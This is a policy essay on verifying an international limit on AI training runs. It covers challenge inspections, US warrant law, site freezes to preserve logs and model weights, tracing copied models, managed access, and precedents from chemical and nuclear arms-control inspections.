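The U.S. Code provisions that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse any request to inspect a facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The convention gives no such right. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a host may protect national security while inspectors are on the site, but it may not use this power to conceal a violation. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. A presidential refusal could therefore be legal in the United States and still break the treaty. This conflict has never arisen in a challenge inspection.

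Other governments have used security arguments without such an exemption. In August 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that without trust between the parties, inspections become a source of intelligence. An Iranian law now requires the government to decide each IAEA request in coordination with the Supreme National Security Council, according to ABNA's *Grossi*. On 15 November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not visit the country's bombed nuclear sites until the war ended and Iran's conditions were met, and suggested that the agency's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked (The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*).

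Iran's fear is understandable, since Israel and the United States have attacked its nuclear sites. But keeping inspectors out has serious consequences. The IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the June 2025 strikes, and the fate of that stockpile has been uncertain since, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

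Even a small exempt site could matter for AI, because 80 H100s running for about a year could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's drafts ban training. A government could also hand a commercial data centre to its defence ministry as soon as it learned of an inspection request, to make the site exempt.

The November draft instead lets sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring, admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas and apply tighter security to those who enter. Scher and colleagues expect some militaries and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, and admit that unequal rules may look unfair. Their access article has no military exemption, so a challenge inspection could in principle reach an army data centre within 24 hours.

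States would have to list their sensitive sites before any inspection request arrives, so that they could not label a site sensitive at the last minute. Ordinary inspection rules would apply to unlisted sites. At listed sites, stricter rules might allow only a few named inspectors to enter and have them watch while host staff operate the instruments. These restrictions would weaken the evidence from the places where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

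### The owner and the courts

Most large training sites in the United States belong to companies, which have constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. American law would probably handle AI inspections as it handles inspections under its chemical weapons statute. According to the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, a federal body called the National Authority must authorise every chemical weapons inspection. An FBI agent accompanies each team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, presumably so that owners don't fear fines for unrelated offences.

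The government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. Its lawyers normally appear alone, so the owner cannot argue against the warrant before the judge decides.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice to the owner | Within six hours of the inspectorate's notice, or as soon as possible | Whenever the National Authority thinks appropriate |
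| Contents of the notice | Reason for choosing the site, times and inspectors' names | The same, plus the requesting state's evidence or reasons |
| If the owner refuses | Administrative search warrant | Criminal search warrant |
| What the judge needs | Proof that the treaty covers the site and the inspectorate chose it properly | Probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring |

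Both the notice and the warrant cause problems for a challenge inspection at an AI site. Because the notice includes the requesting state's evidence, the operator learns what the inspectors suspect and can decide what to delete. The National Authority can limit the damage by delivering the notice at the gate. The warrant requires probable cause, a reasonable factual basis for believing that a search will find evidence of a crime, which is a higher standard than most treaties set. An alarm from a detector whose alarms are right only 8% of the time, as in the earlier example of 100 monitored sites, would probably not meet that standard on its own. China would then have to give an American judge some of its intelligence on an American company.

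A warrant might take a few hours if the papers are ready, or a day or two if the judge wants more evidence. Once a judge has signed it, anyone who wilfully refuses entry or delays the inspection breaks the law. The company could still ask a court to cancel the warrant, arguing that it covers too many systems, that the evidence is thin, or that showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors takes its property without compensation. Judges rarely stop a search in advance, but a temporary restraining order can last 14 days under federal court rules, almost five times as long as the 69-hour training run in the earlier examples. A lawsuit over compensation could last years without delaying the inspectors.

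A company could do more damage by challenging the implementing law itself as unconstitutional. If a court suspended the law while it considered the case, every contested inspection in the country might have to wait. It would be safer to have the challenge heard when Congress passes the law than during the first crisis.

Lawyers can prepare warrant applications for every declared site and keep a judge on call. This saves only drafting time, because they cannot obtain a criminal warrant until there are grounds for suspicion, and the files would need constant updating. Advance consent would save more time. A company could agree to inspections as a condition of operating more than 16 H100s. American chemical law does not allow this approach, because the agreements that settle which computers and records inspectors may see cannot limit the owner's right to refuse them entry (U.S. Code). Other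 American industries already accept more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

With advance consent, the owner could no longer have a judge review a foreign government's accusation, and companies would certainly resist it. It would also not cover an undeclared warehouse, whose owner has signed no agreement, so the government would still need a criminal warrant to enter one.

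In China a company could hardly delay an inspection that the leadership had approved. Chinese inspectors in the United States might have to wait for a judge as well as the government, whereas American inspectors in China would have to wait only for the government. Under general treaty law, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lets host states take account of constitutional limits on searches. If an AI agreement omitted that provision, the United States would be responsible for any delay in its courts. The Senate might then refuse to approve the agreement, unless Congress had already made consent to inspection a condition of running a large cluster.

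## How evidence can be kept in place until inspectors enter

A council, a visa office or a judge can hold up an inspection, and the site's operator can use the delay to get rid of evidence. Arms control agreements have reduced this danger by controlling what leaves a site while inspectors wait outside. Their rules suit missiles and drums of chemicals, which leave through a gate, but an operator can also send a model's weights out over a network cable.

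### Watching the exits

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state must start recording the vehicles that leave a suspected site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Traffic logs, photographs or video are enough. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they receive these records and take over the monitoring. The host state may learn of the inspection only 12 hours before the landing, so vehicles can leave unrecorded for a full day after it is notified.

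The inspectors may then look inside departing vehicles, within limits that protect secrets. They may not search people or private cars, or unreasonably delay the site's normal work. Exempting people and private cars makes sense for chemical weapons because a production line is too large to remove that way, but someone could leave a training site with the model's weights on a memory card.

New START was stricter. Within an hour of the time set for naming a base, the host had to stop moving missiles and any container or vehicle large enough to hold one, according to *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty. It also had to stop certain work, including opening silo doors and handling the warheads on missiles. Inspectors then received figures for the base as it stood at the start of the restrictions. These restrictions are the closest precedent for a site freeze, a duty to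 leave equipment, data and network links unchanged from the moment an inspection is announced.

Under the INF treaty, American inspectors continuously monitored the Votkinsk missile plant. They guarded the gate in shifts and patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They also used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured trucks and railway wagons so that a computer could determine whether a banned missile would fit inside (Los Angeles Times (1989)). Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Utah with four cameras and a striped pole.

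The Americans also installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the second stage of missiles inside railway wagons. Votkinsk had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, and inspectors could use the measurement to tell them apart. According to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, a missile left the plant in March 1990 while the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready. US Secretary of State James Baker intervened personally, in what the Los Angeles Times (1990) believed was the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. The machine was working by the end of the month (Federation of American Scientists).

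The crisis ended well, but it exposed a gap that would be much more serious at a data centre. If traffic continues while the two sides argue about a monitoring device, a two-minute argument gives an operator enough time to send out a model. An AI agreement should therefore keep a link closed whenever its monitor is broken or in dispute.

MIRI's drafts go further than the chemical convention by allowing surveillance of the site during the 24 hours before access and letting officials inspect "any people or vehicles leaving the site". Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, these officials would come from a member state. The September version, on If Anyone Builds It, also lets the agency's own staff do these inspections. Neither version explains how the officials would reach the site before the inspectors do. Searches would also have to be extremely thorough, because a card the size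 of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. American employees would probably object less if American police searched them while Chinese officials watched than if the Chinese officials did the searching.

None of these rules covers data sent over a network. A one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, so an operator could send it more than a thousand times during the 24-hour wait. The November draft requires operators to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and forbids them to destroy chips without oversight, but it has no comparable rule for data.

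### Records lost or contested during a stand-off

Inspectors can lose evidence they have already found if the inspected state is able to take it back. This happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council had ordered the country to disclose and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. In September 1991 a team led by David Kay of the IAEA found papers about the nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials took the papers and returned them hours later with some missing.

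The next day the team searched another building and refused to surrender the documents it had found, so Iraqi forces held its 44 members in the car park for four days. The inspectors used a satellite phone to describe their situation to journalists around the world. Under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq let them leave with the documents once the two sides had made an inventory.

The inspectors had no such advantage in July 1992, when Iraq refused to let a UN team into the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, where the team expected to find weapons records. The team watched the exits from parked cars for 17 days, amid hostile demonstrations, and withdrew after a man tried to stab one of its members. A new team went in six days later, under a compromise about the inspectors' nationalities, and found nothing significant. By then Iraq had had more than three weeks to clear the building,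 including six days when nobody was watching the exits. While the watch lasted, it could have kept Iraq from taking paper records out of the building, but not from burning them inside.

Digital evidence is easier to put out of reach. In May 2015 Quebec tax investigators raided the Montreal office of the taxi-app company Uber, and staff at its San Francisco headquarters remotely logged out the office's computers. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Uber had used such methods in at least two dozen raids abroad. The company replied that it needed them to protect data, for example on a lost laptop. Because that use is legitimate, an agreement would have to make the software unusable during an inspection rather than ban it entirely.

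During a 2009 raid, European competition inspectors told a Czech energy group to block several managers' email accounts. Somebody unblocked one account, and staff diverted incoming messages away from others. The European Commission fined the group €2.5 million in 2012.

In a later case, the Commission raided International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings, in 2023. During the raid, a senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission's experts noticed the deletion and recovered the messages. IFF admitted the facts and cooperated, and in June 2024 the Commission fined it €15.9 million, half of what it would otherwise have paid.

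Inspectors recovered the IFF messages because they physically had the phone and the deletion was clumsy. An operator who plans a model's deletion in advance can make recovery much harder. In all three corporate cases, the company's staff still controlled the systems that held the evidence. An order to preserve records does little to protect the evidence if the people under suspicion have to carry it out.

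### What a site freeze would have to cover

New START's one-hour deadline for starting a freeze is too long for a training site, because a single 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry 45 terabytes in that time. The freeze would have to begin before anyone on site knew about it. The inspectorate could do this through a preinstalled network switch that it can set remotely to a restricted mode, notifying the host state and the operator at the same moment.

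Governments would be right to worry about such a switch, because a hacker could use it to disconnect a country's data centres. Designers could limit the damage by making the switch able only to restrict traffic and by requiring two inspectorate officials to authorise each use.

The table sets out what a reasonable freeze might contain.

| Part of the site | Rule during the freeze |
|---|---|
| High-speed links to other sites and outside storage | Closed |
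| Connections to customers | Open at a limited speed, with a record of everything sent |
| Remote administration | Closed, except for cooling, power and fire safety |
| Training jobs | Save a snapshot, then pause with the power on |
| Jobs that answer customers' questions | Continue, if the inspectorate already holds the model's hash |
| Stored files | Staff may add files but not change or delete any |
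| Encryption keys | No changes, with sealed copies held off site |
| Chips and cabling | Stay as they are |

Operators can preserve evidence from training jobs by saving a snapshot of the chips' working memory and then pausing the jobs. Cutting the power would erase that memory, and letting the jobs continue might complete a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s have about 800 terabytes of memory, so a storage system that writes one terabyte a second could save all of it in 13 minutes. An honest operator could resume the run later and would lose only time.

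A dishonest operator could write software that detects signs of a freeze, such as a sudden slowdown of the network, and automatically deletes the evidence, so the ban on deletion should apply all the time. The storage system could keep every deleted model file for 30 days, under a lock that the operator's administrators cannot override. This would be inexpensive, since the 68 snapshots of the largest K2-Horizon model would fit on 26 two-terabyte drives, which would cost about $2,300 in total at the 2024 price of $90 each.

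Encryption keys need the same protection. Data centres commonly encrypt stored files, and destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once. To prevent this, the operator could divide a spare key between the host state and the inspectorate, so that neither could use it alone.

#### Copies and hashes of the logs

Logs of jobs and file transfers are small enough to copy continuously to a place outside the operator's control. The host state and the inspectorate could each hold an encrypted copy and part of the key, and could combine the parts only after an inspection had been authorised. The operator could no longer delete embarrassing but lawful records, and both copies would be targets for spies.

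Hashes add a cheap check on those copies. Every hour, the logging system would combine the new entries with the previous hour's hash and calculate the next one:

new hash = H(previous hash + this hour's log)

H is the hash function, and the plus sign means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Because each hash depends on the one before, an operator who altered an entry from March would change every hash since March. The operator sends each hash to the inspectorate as soon as it exists. At 32 bytes an hour, a year of hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes. A hash cannot restore a deleted log, so the copies are still necessary. Neither hashes nor copies protect against entries that were false when the system wrote them.

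Hashes can also serve as an inventory. When a freeze begins, the system could hash every stored file, starting with the logs and model weights. Hashing ten petabytes at one terabyte a second would take almost three hours. If inspectors later wanted to remove a drive, both sides could compare its contents with the list of hashes, much as the two sides in Baghdad made an inventory of the documents.

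#### Services that stay up

Some customers, including hospitals and emergency services that use a site's models, need it to keep running, but their connections are also the weakest point in the freeze. Suppose 10,000 H100s work in groups of eight, and each group produces 10,000 tokens (fragments of text averaging about four bytes) a second. The whole site would then send out about 400 megabits of text a second. This is a small fraction of the link's full speed, but it adds up to more than four terabytes a day, enough to hide a one-terabyte model being sent out.

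Limiting the customer connections to 400 megabits per second would lengthen the transfer of that model from 80 seconds to at least 5.6 hours. If the operator could disguise only a tenth of the traffic, the transfer would take 2.3 days. A limit would therefore protect evidence fairly well if inspectors enter within 24 hours, but poorly if they take five days.

The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose would help with longer waits. If a tenth of its records were false, checking 44 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. But the operator would have to keep customers' answers until inspectors finished checking, even if it had promised to retain nothing. Services that produce images or video send far more data and would probably have to move to other sites.

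### What a freeze costs

The cost of a freeze depends mostly on whether customers' services continue. If H100s rent for $2.50 an hour, a site with 10,000 of them earns $600,000 a day when fully rented. A complete shutdown would cost all of that. If 60% of the chips run these services and stay on, freezing the other 40% costs $240,000 a day.

| Length of the freeze | Everything stops | Only training stops |
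|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, the wait in MIRI's drafts | $600,000 | $240,000 |
| Five days, the longest wait under the Chemical Weapons Convention | $3 million | $1.2 million |

At a site with 100,000 chips, every figure would be ten times as large. Operators might also owe customers compensation. A contract that promises 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, and a one-day shutdown would reduce availability to 96.7%. Large companies can move some customers to other sites, but only if those sites have spare chips.

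False alarms would multiply these costs. At the earlier estimate of one false alarm a day across 100 honest sites, freezing 10,000 chips for 24 hours each time would cost operators about $88 million a year if only training stopped, or $219 million if all work on the chips stopped. Governments could compensate honest operators from a common fund. They could also freeze chips only after a second source confirms an alarm, but waiting for confirmation would give a dishonest operator more time to hide evidence.

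A rival could request a freeze just to slow a competitor down, so freezes need a time limit. It would be better to end a freeze 24 hours after the inspectors get in than 24 hours after it starts, because the host state could wait out a fixed limit by keeping the inspectors at the airport. A host state that delayed them would then prolong the freeze on its own site, whereas under the existing treaties delay does it no harm. The inspectorate would have to lift the freeze if its team arrived late.

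### Rights that follow the copies

If the records show that a model left the site before the freeze, inspectors also need access to the places that received it. An agreement could extend the original authorisation to those places and freeze them immediately, without a new vote. A new vote could let the suspected state veto the second inspection after failing to prevent the first.

MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would also make it harder to follow copies of a model. If the operator sent a model to five sites, and each of those sent it to four more, inspectors would have 25 sites to visit, five more than the limit. An agreement could count all of them as one inspection, although a hostile state might then use weak evidence to get inspectors into many of its neighbour's data centres. Requiring a transfer record for each additional site would limit that.

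Copies that cross a border are harder to follow. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes every member responsible for forbidden research on its territory, so none of the three governments could shift responsibility to the others. But the draft doesn't give inspectors a right to follow a file from one country to the next.

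The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a partial precedent. Its members must be able to order a company to preserve data quickly while a foreign government prepares a formal request to see it, and they keep a contact point available day and night. The data can therefore be preserved urgently, while access waits for a court. The United States is a member, but China is not. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement and require preservation within minutes. It would still not bind countries that hadn't joined, and a copy on a single drive in one of them would be enough for a model to survive.

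Even with full cooperation, inspectors could not be sure that every copy was gone, because they cannot trace copies past a transfer that nobody recorded. They could destroy the 25 copies they had traced and still not know whether there was a 26th. Tracing copies is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of places where somebody could use the model and may lead inspectors to the people who sent it.

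### Inspectors and instruments already on site

A freeze is less important if the inspectorate already has staff at the site, or instruments like the IAEA's cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them from doing so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied past agreements and conclude that AI verification should follow the same pattern, relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as the backstop.

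*Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists the instruments that MIRI's September draft would allow at declared clusters, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The inspectorate could also rerun declared work at its own facility. Measuring network traffic could let inspectors monitor the cable much as they monitored the gate at Votkinsk, but the article does not provide for restricting that traffic.

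Monitoring equipment is useful only while the host state tolerates it. In February 2021 Iran stopped letting the IAEA see recordings from some of the agency's equipment, but promised to keep them until the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2022, with the deal still not restored, Iran removed 27 cameras, and the agency no longer had a continuous record of what happened at those sites. An AI inspectorate would need to send its recordings, or at least their hashes, out of the country as they are made.

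Whole-lab inspection, which Dan Hendrycks suggested, goes well beyond instruments. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article argues that verification need not wait for years of research into tamper-resistant devices that protect secrets, because AI companies already record most of what inspectors would need, and inspectors could use AI to search those records for violations.

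This would solve much of the timing problem. Inspectors could see a forbidden run while it was happening, question the people running it and watch whether they deleted anything. They could also check rules that can't be monitored with power meters, such as limits on the kinds of skill a company trains into its models. Such access might reveal too much, but few alternatives would be as fast.

Inspectors with read-only access who cannot copy a log lose that evidence if the company deletes it. They also see only the systems that the company connects to their accounts, so a dishonest company could leave out a cluster. A lasting copy of the logs and an independent power meter would solve most of these problems.

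A voluntary version already exists within one country. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called this access the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. Anthropic immediately committed to providing it. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

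By mid-October, Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hardware, office space and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access, and some need approval to publish.

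These arrangements provide useful practice, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for American law to require embedded evaluators. But they would not yet satisfy a foreign government. The company chooses its evaluators, and no treaty gives them rights if it withdraws their access. Six people could staff little more than one post around the clock. Rerunning a training run requires the model's design, which METR's staff may not see. Beijing would also want a say in choosing the inspectors, as Washington would for inspections in Shenzhen. Amodei leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the last of three steps and considers verifying their compliance a serious challenge.

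Under MIRI's November draft, the United States and China would place foreign auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies, to detect forbidden research. The draft could easily also require these auditors to make sure that a site freeze is working until the inspection team arrives.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Resident inspectors and network switches can preserve evidence only at sites the inspectorate knows about. AI Frontiers would rely on chip tracking to find hidden projects. Governments would obtain production and sales records from the few companies that make the chips, compare them with the chips at known sites, and check the result against satellite images and electricity use.

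The comparison would have to be very accurate. Ten thousand chips are only about 0.05% of the world's frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI could not identify the owners of more than a fifth of the total. Governments with the manufacturers' records should do much better, but chips also break, change hands and get smuggled across borders. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

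When an intelligence agency or a whistleblower points to a hidden cluster, inspectors still have to travel there. The site will have no approved switch, deposited hashes or outside copies of its logs. Until inspectors arrive, the host state could order the local telecommunications company to cut the building's connections and keep its own records of where data went, and police could seal the exits.

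Inspectors have more time at a small site. With 1,000 H100s or fewer, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a month or longer, so a team that arrives within a day or two of a tip may well find it unfinished. The team has to arrive without warning, however, and existing treaties give the host state at least some notice.

That notice is harmless if a company has hidden the cluster from its own government, because the government would want to help. If the government is hiding the cluster, the police at the exits and the engineers at the telecommunications company work for the government under suspicion. In that case, the inspectorate would need its own people outside the building before it sent the notice, and only staff already based in the country could get there in time.

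## How much inspectors may see

Inspectors can reach a training site within hours, before any files are removed, and still learn almost nothing if the host state decides what they may see. Most disputes over access arise because the host state wants to keep something secret, and often the secret is not a violation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that almost all the visits Iraqi officials obstructed in the 1990s involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or his Special Security Office. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons,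 which contributed to the 2003 war.

### Why some agreements that both sides want never happen

Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, ask why rivals so seldom limit their weapons when an arms race costs both of them so much. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Arming is expensive, so both sides would gain from an agreement to limit it.
2. Each side could gain still more by cheating in secret, so an agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet.
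3. If satellites and spies can't provide that much, the monitored state has to let the other side in.
4. Access reveals more than compliance. It can also expose weaknesses that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.
5. Past some level of access, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. The monitored state can foresee this and won't open up that far.

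An agreement that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if

least access that deters cheating ≤ most access that the monitored state can safely give

The argument depends on the fourth premise. Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open every building without harming itself.

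In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little it had, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A government that is behind in AI might also worry about inspectors seeing its idle chips and failed training runs.

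These cases show what officials feared, but they can't prove that removing the fear would have led to agreements. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that the problem of espionage matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle, and China may not be. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing may see proposals for limits as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. If so, better-designed inspections would not be enough to persuade China to negotiate.

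How much an inspection exposes depends on what other secret work happens at the site. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and often civilian, so inspecting them reveals fairly little else. Checking that nobody is assembling warheads could mean visiting many military bases. Daley, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), places AI between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is conspicuous, like a silo, but its chips may do commercial research, intelligence analysis and military work in the same week, much as a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

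AI also makes the fourth premise harsher, because an inspector who leaves with a file of weights has the model itself.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of an AI pause, suggests that negotiators may have little room. In the model, cooperation can last only while the monitoring that deters cheating costs each country no more than the country gains from the pause. In the main example, which uses assumed figures, that holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. The cost covers resources such as staff and equipment but not the security risks of transparency. If governments valued the secrets they would lose as highly as the money they would spend, the total cost would double, and the example would allow no agreement.

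### Managed access and the right to log off

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem through managed access, meaning entry under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation. Under the rules published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computer systems, and turn off devices that display data. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings, or rooms within a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

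These limits are reasonable at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in tanks, pipes and residues, and the control room computers would mostly reveal trade secrets. If inspectors are suspicious of a covered object or a room, the host can lift a corner of the cover or let them look in from the doorway.

Nearly all the evidence at a training site is behind a login. If the host logged off its systems, inspectors could not see the weights, job logs, storage records or list of file hashes. Turning off the displays could hide the power readings too. Neither step would break any rule, and inspectors would be left with only the racks and cables to examine.

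Logging off would also make it less useful to choose rooms at random. Ten thousand H100s fit in about 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If a forbidden run used a tenth of those servers, 30 picked at random would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But a server running a forbidden job looks like any other from the outside, so picking one helps inspectors only if they can read what is on it. An AI agreement should therefore limit the right to log off to systems it names, such as payroll and office email. On all other systems, the host could blank a screen showing something sensitive, but would have to leave the system running and offer inspectors another way to get the answer.

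The chemical treaty requires a host to seek "alternative means" of resolving a suspicion, but that phrase needs a much stricter meaning for training sites. The substitute would have to settle the same question as the withheld record and rest on evidence that the host could not have altered after learning of the inspection. A tour, a manager's signed statement or a freshly printed report would meet neither requirement.

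Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify the use of AI chips: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could serve as alternatives, so a host that refused to open a log could instead offer inspectors a network tap's records and interviews with the engineers. The agreement should let the inspectors choose the alternative, since a host would pick whichever revealed least. However, the methods available now rely mostly on people, whom a host state can intimidate, and the technical methods still need a lot of work.

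### What a host could offer instead

Shih and colleagues describe the different approaches to verification as complementary. The same is true of the four substitutes below, which have different weaknesses.

#### Read-only logs

Inspectors with read-only access to the job log can see which job ran on which chips, when, and who submitted it, but they can't see jobs that were never logged. They can follow up anything odd, such as a supposed inference test that used 5,000 chips for two days.

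Of the four options, read-only access exposes the most confidential information. A log shows how often a company runs experiments, which ideas it dropped and which engineers a rival should try to hire. According to Lawfare, people can later recall whatever they have seen, whereas programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the task requires, and both sides can check that code byte by byte. But read-only access is also the most readily available substitute, because companies already keep these records and METR's staff inside Anthropic already work with something similar.

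#### Reruns in a jointly trusted data centre

An operator can hardly be expected to let a rival rerun its training on the rival's own computers, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties jointly build, maintain and guard, where neither can read the other's data. The operator sends encrypted files there, and software checks them against hashes that the operator deposited earlier. The other government supplies tests, which it keeps secret so that the operator can't prepare a model to pass them, and only the results leave the data centre.

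The centre could be small, since 1,000 H100s could rerun five of the 67 stretches of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a little over two days. The centre could also be used to test what a finished model can do, which power meters cannot measure.

A shared testing site would reveal only the test results if it worked, but a failure could expose everything, because both countries' most valuable files would pass through one building. A hostile test could also hide pieces of a model in its results, so each side would want to examine the other's test code, which conflicts with keeping the tests secret.

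Several leading chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data from a machine's owner while the chip works on it. But Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the things that still have to be built. After AI company employees appealed for such tools in July 2026, the engineering firm Amodo published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The article describes Amodo's pilot system for reruns, which covers one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a test bed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the failures. This is the right kind of testing, but Amodo's one-rack pilot is far smaller than a site with 10,000 chips.

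#### Answers limited to yes or no

Inspectors usually need to know only whether a log contains a forbidden run, and a machine could tell them that without showing them anything else. The missile scanner at Votkinsk was similar in that it could pick out the banned type of missile without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, the scanner could not catch every violation, but it helped persuade both governments that inspections were safe enough, after earlier talks had stalled over "anytime anywhere" access.

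This method protects model weights better than it protects smaller secrets. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so inspectors could ask questions for centuries without reconstructing it. But suppose inspectors know that a training run used between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP and may ask whether it exceeded any figure they choose. By splitting the remaining range with each question, they could find the run's size to within half a percent in ten questions. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may repeat them.

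The Chinese scholar Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. According to Lawfare, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated how several parties can inspect the code that performs such a check. The hard part is making sure the input is accurate, because even a perfect proof gives a false answer if it is based on a false log. If the check returns only "no", inspectors who suspect a mistake also have little basis for disputing it.

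#### Equipment that both sides have examined

Network taps and power sensors can show whether a site's activity matches its declarations, but they may leak more than that if someone has hidden a transmitter or a back door in them. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. But a tap or a sensor doesn't need such a chip, so the two governments could build it from older, simpler components in a factory they both supervise. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect the strongest network taps to need redesigned hardware around the AI chips.

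Another solution is to avoid shared chips. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that adversaries can agree to physical inspection but will probably never trust the same silicon, and describes a workaround by Cankaya that uses optical splitters. A splitter is a passive part that copies the light in a fibre, so each government can read the same signal with its own machine. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a similar design, which controls how information moves between the tap, an auditing area and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. With these designs, inspectors would only have to guard a room and check what leaves it, which they have done for decades. Nobody has yet used one in an agreement between rival states.

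### Would inspections reveal anything new?

Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, warns that better monitoring can also make spying easier. The AI tools that find a forbidden run in monitoring data can also extract other information. A series of harmless reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, hiring and publications, and a rival could store the data until it had better tools. Daley expects a vicious circle in which states that fear spying restrict their data, leaving doubt about their compliance that leads to demands for more access.

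The same month, AI Frontiers argued the opposite in its case for whole-lab inspection. The article claims that letting inspectors in would not change much, because a determined state can already steal most of what they would see. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, insiders take bribes, and hackers get into networks. Harack and colleagues observe that if spying has already revealed everything an inspection might expose, there is no trade-off left between inspection and secrecy.

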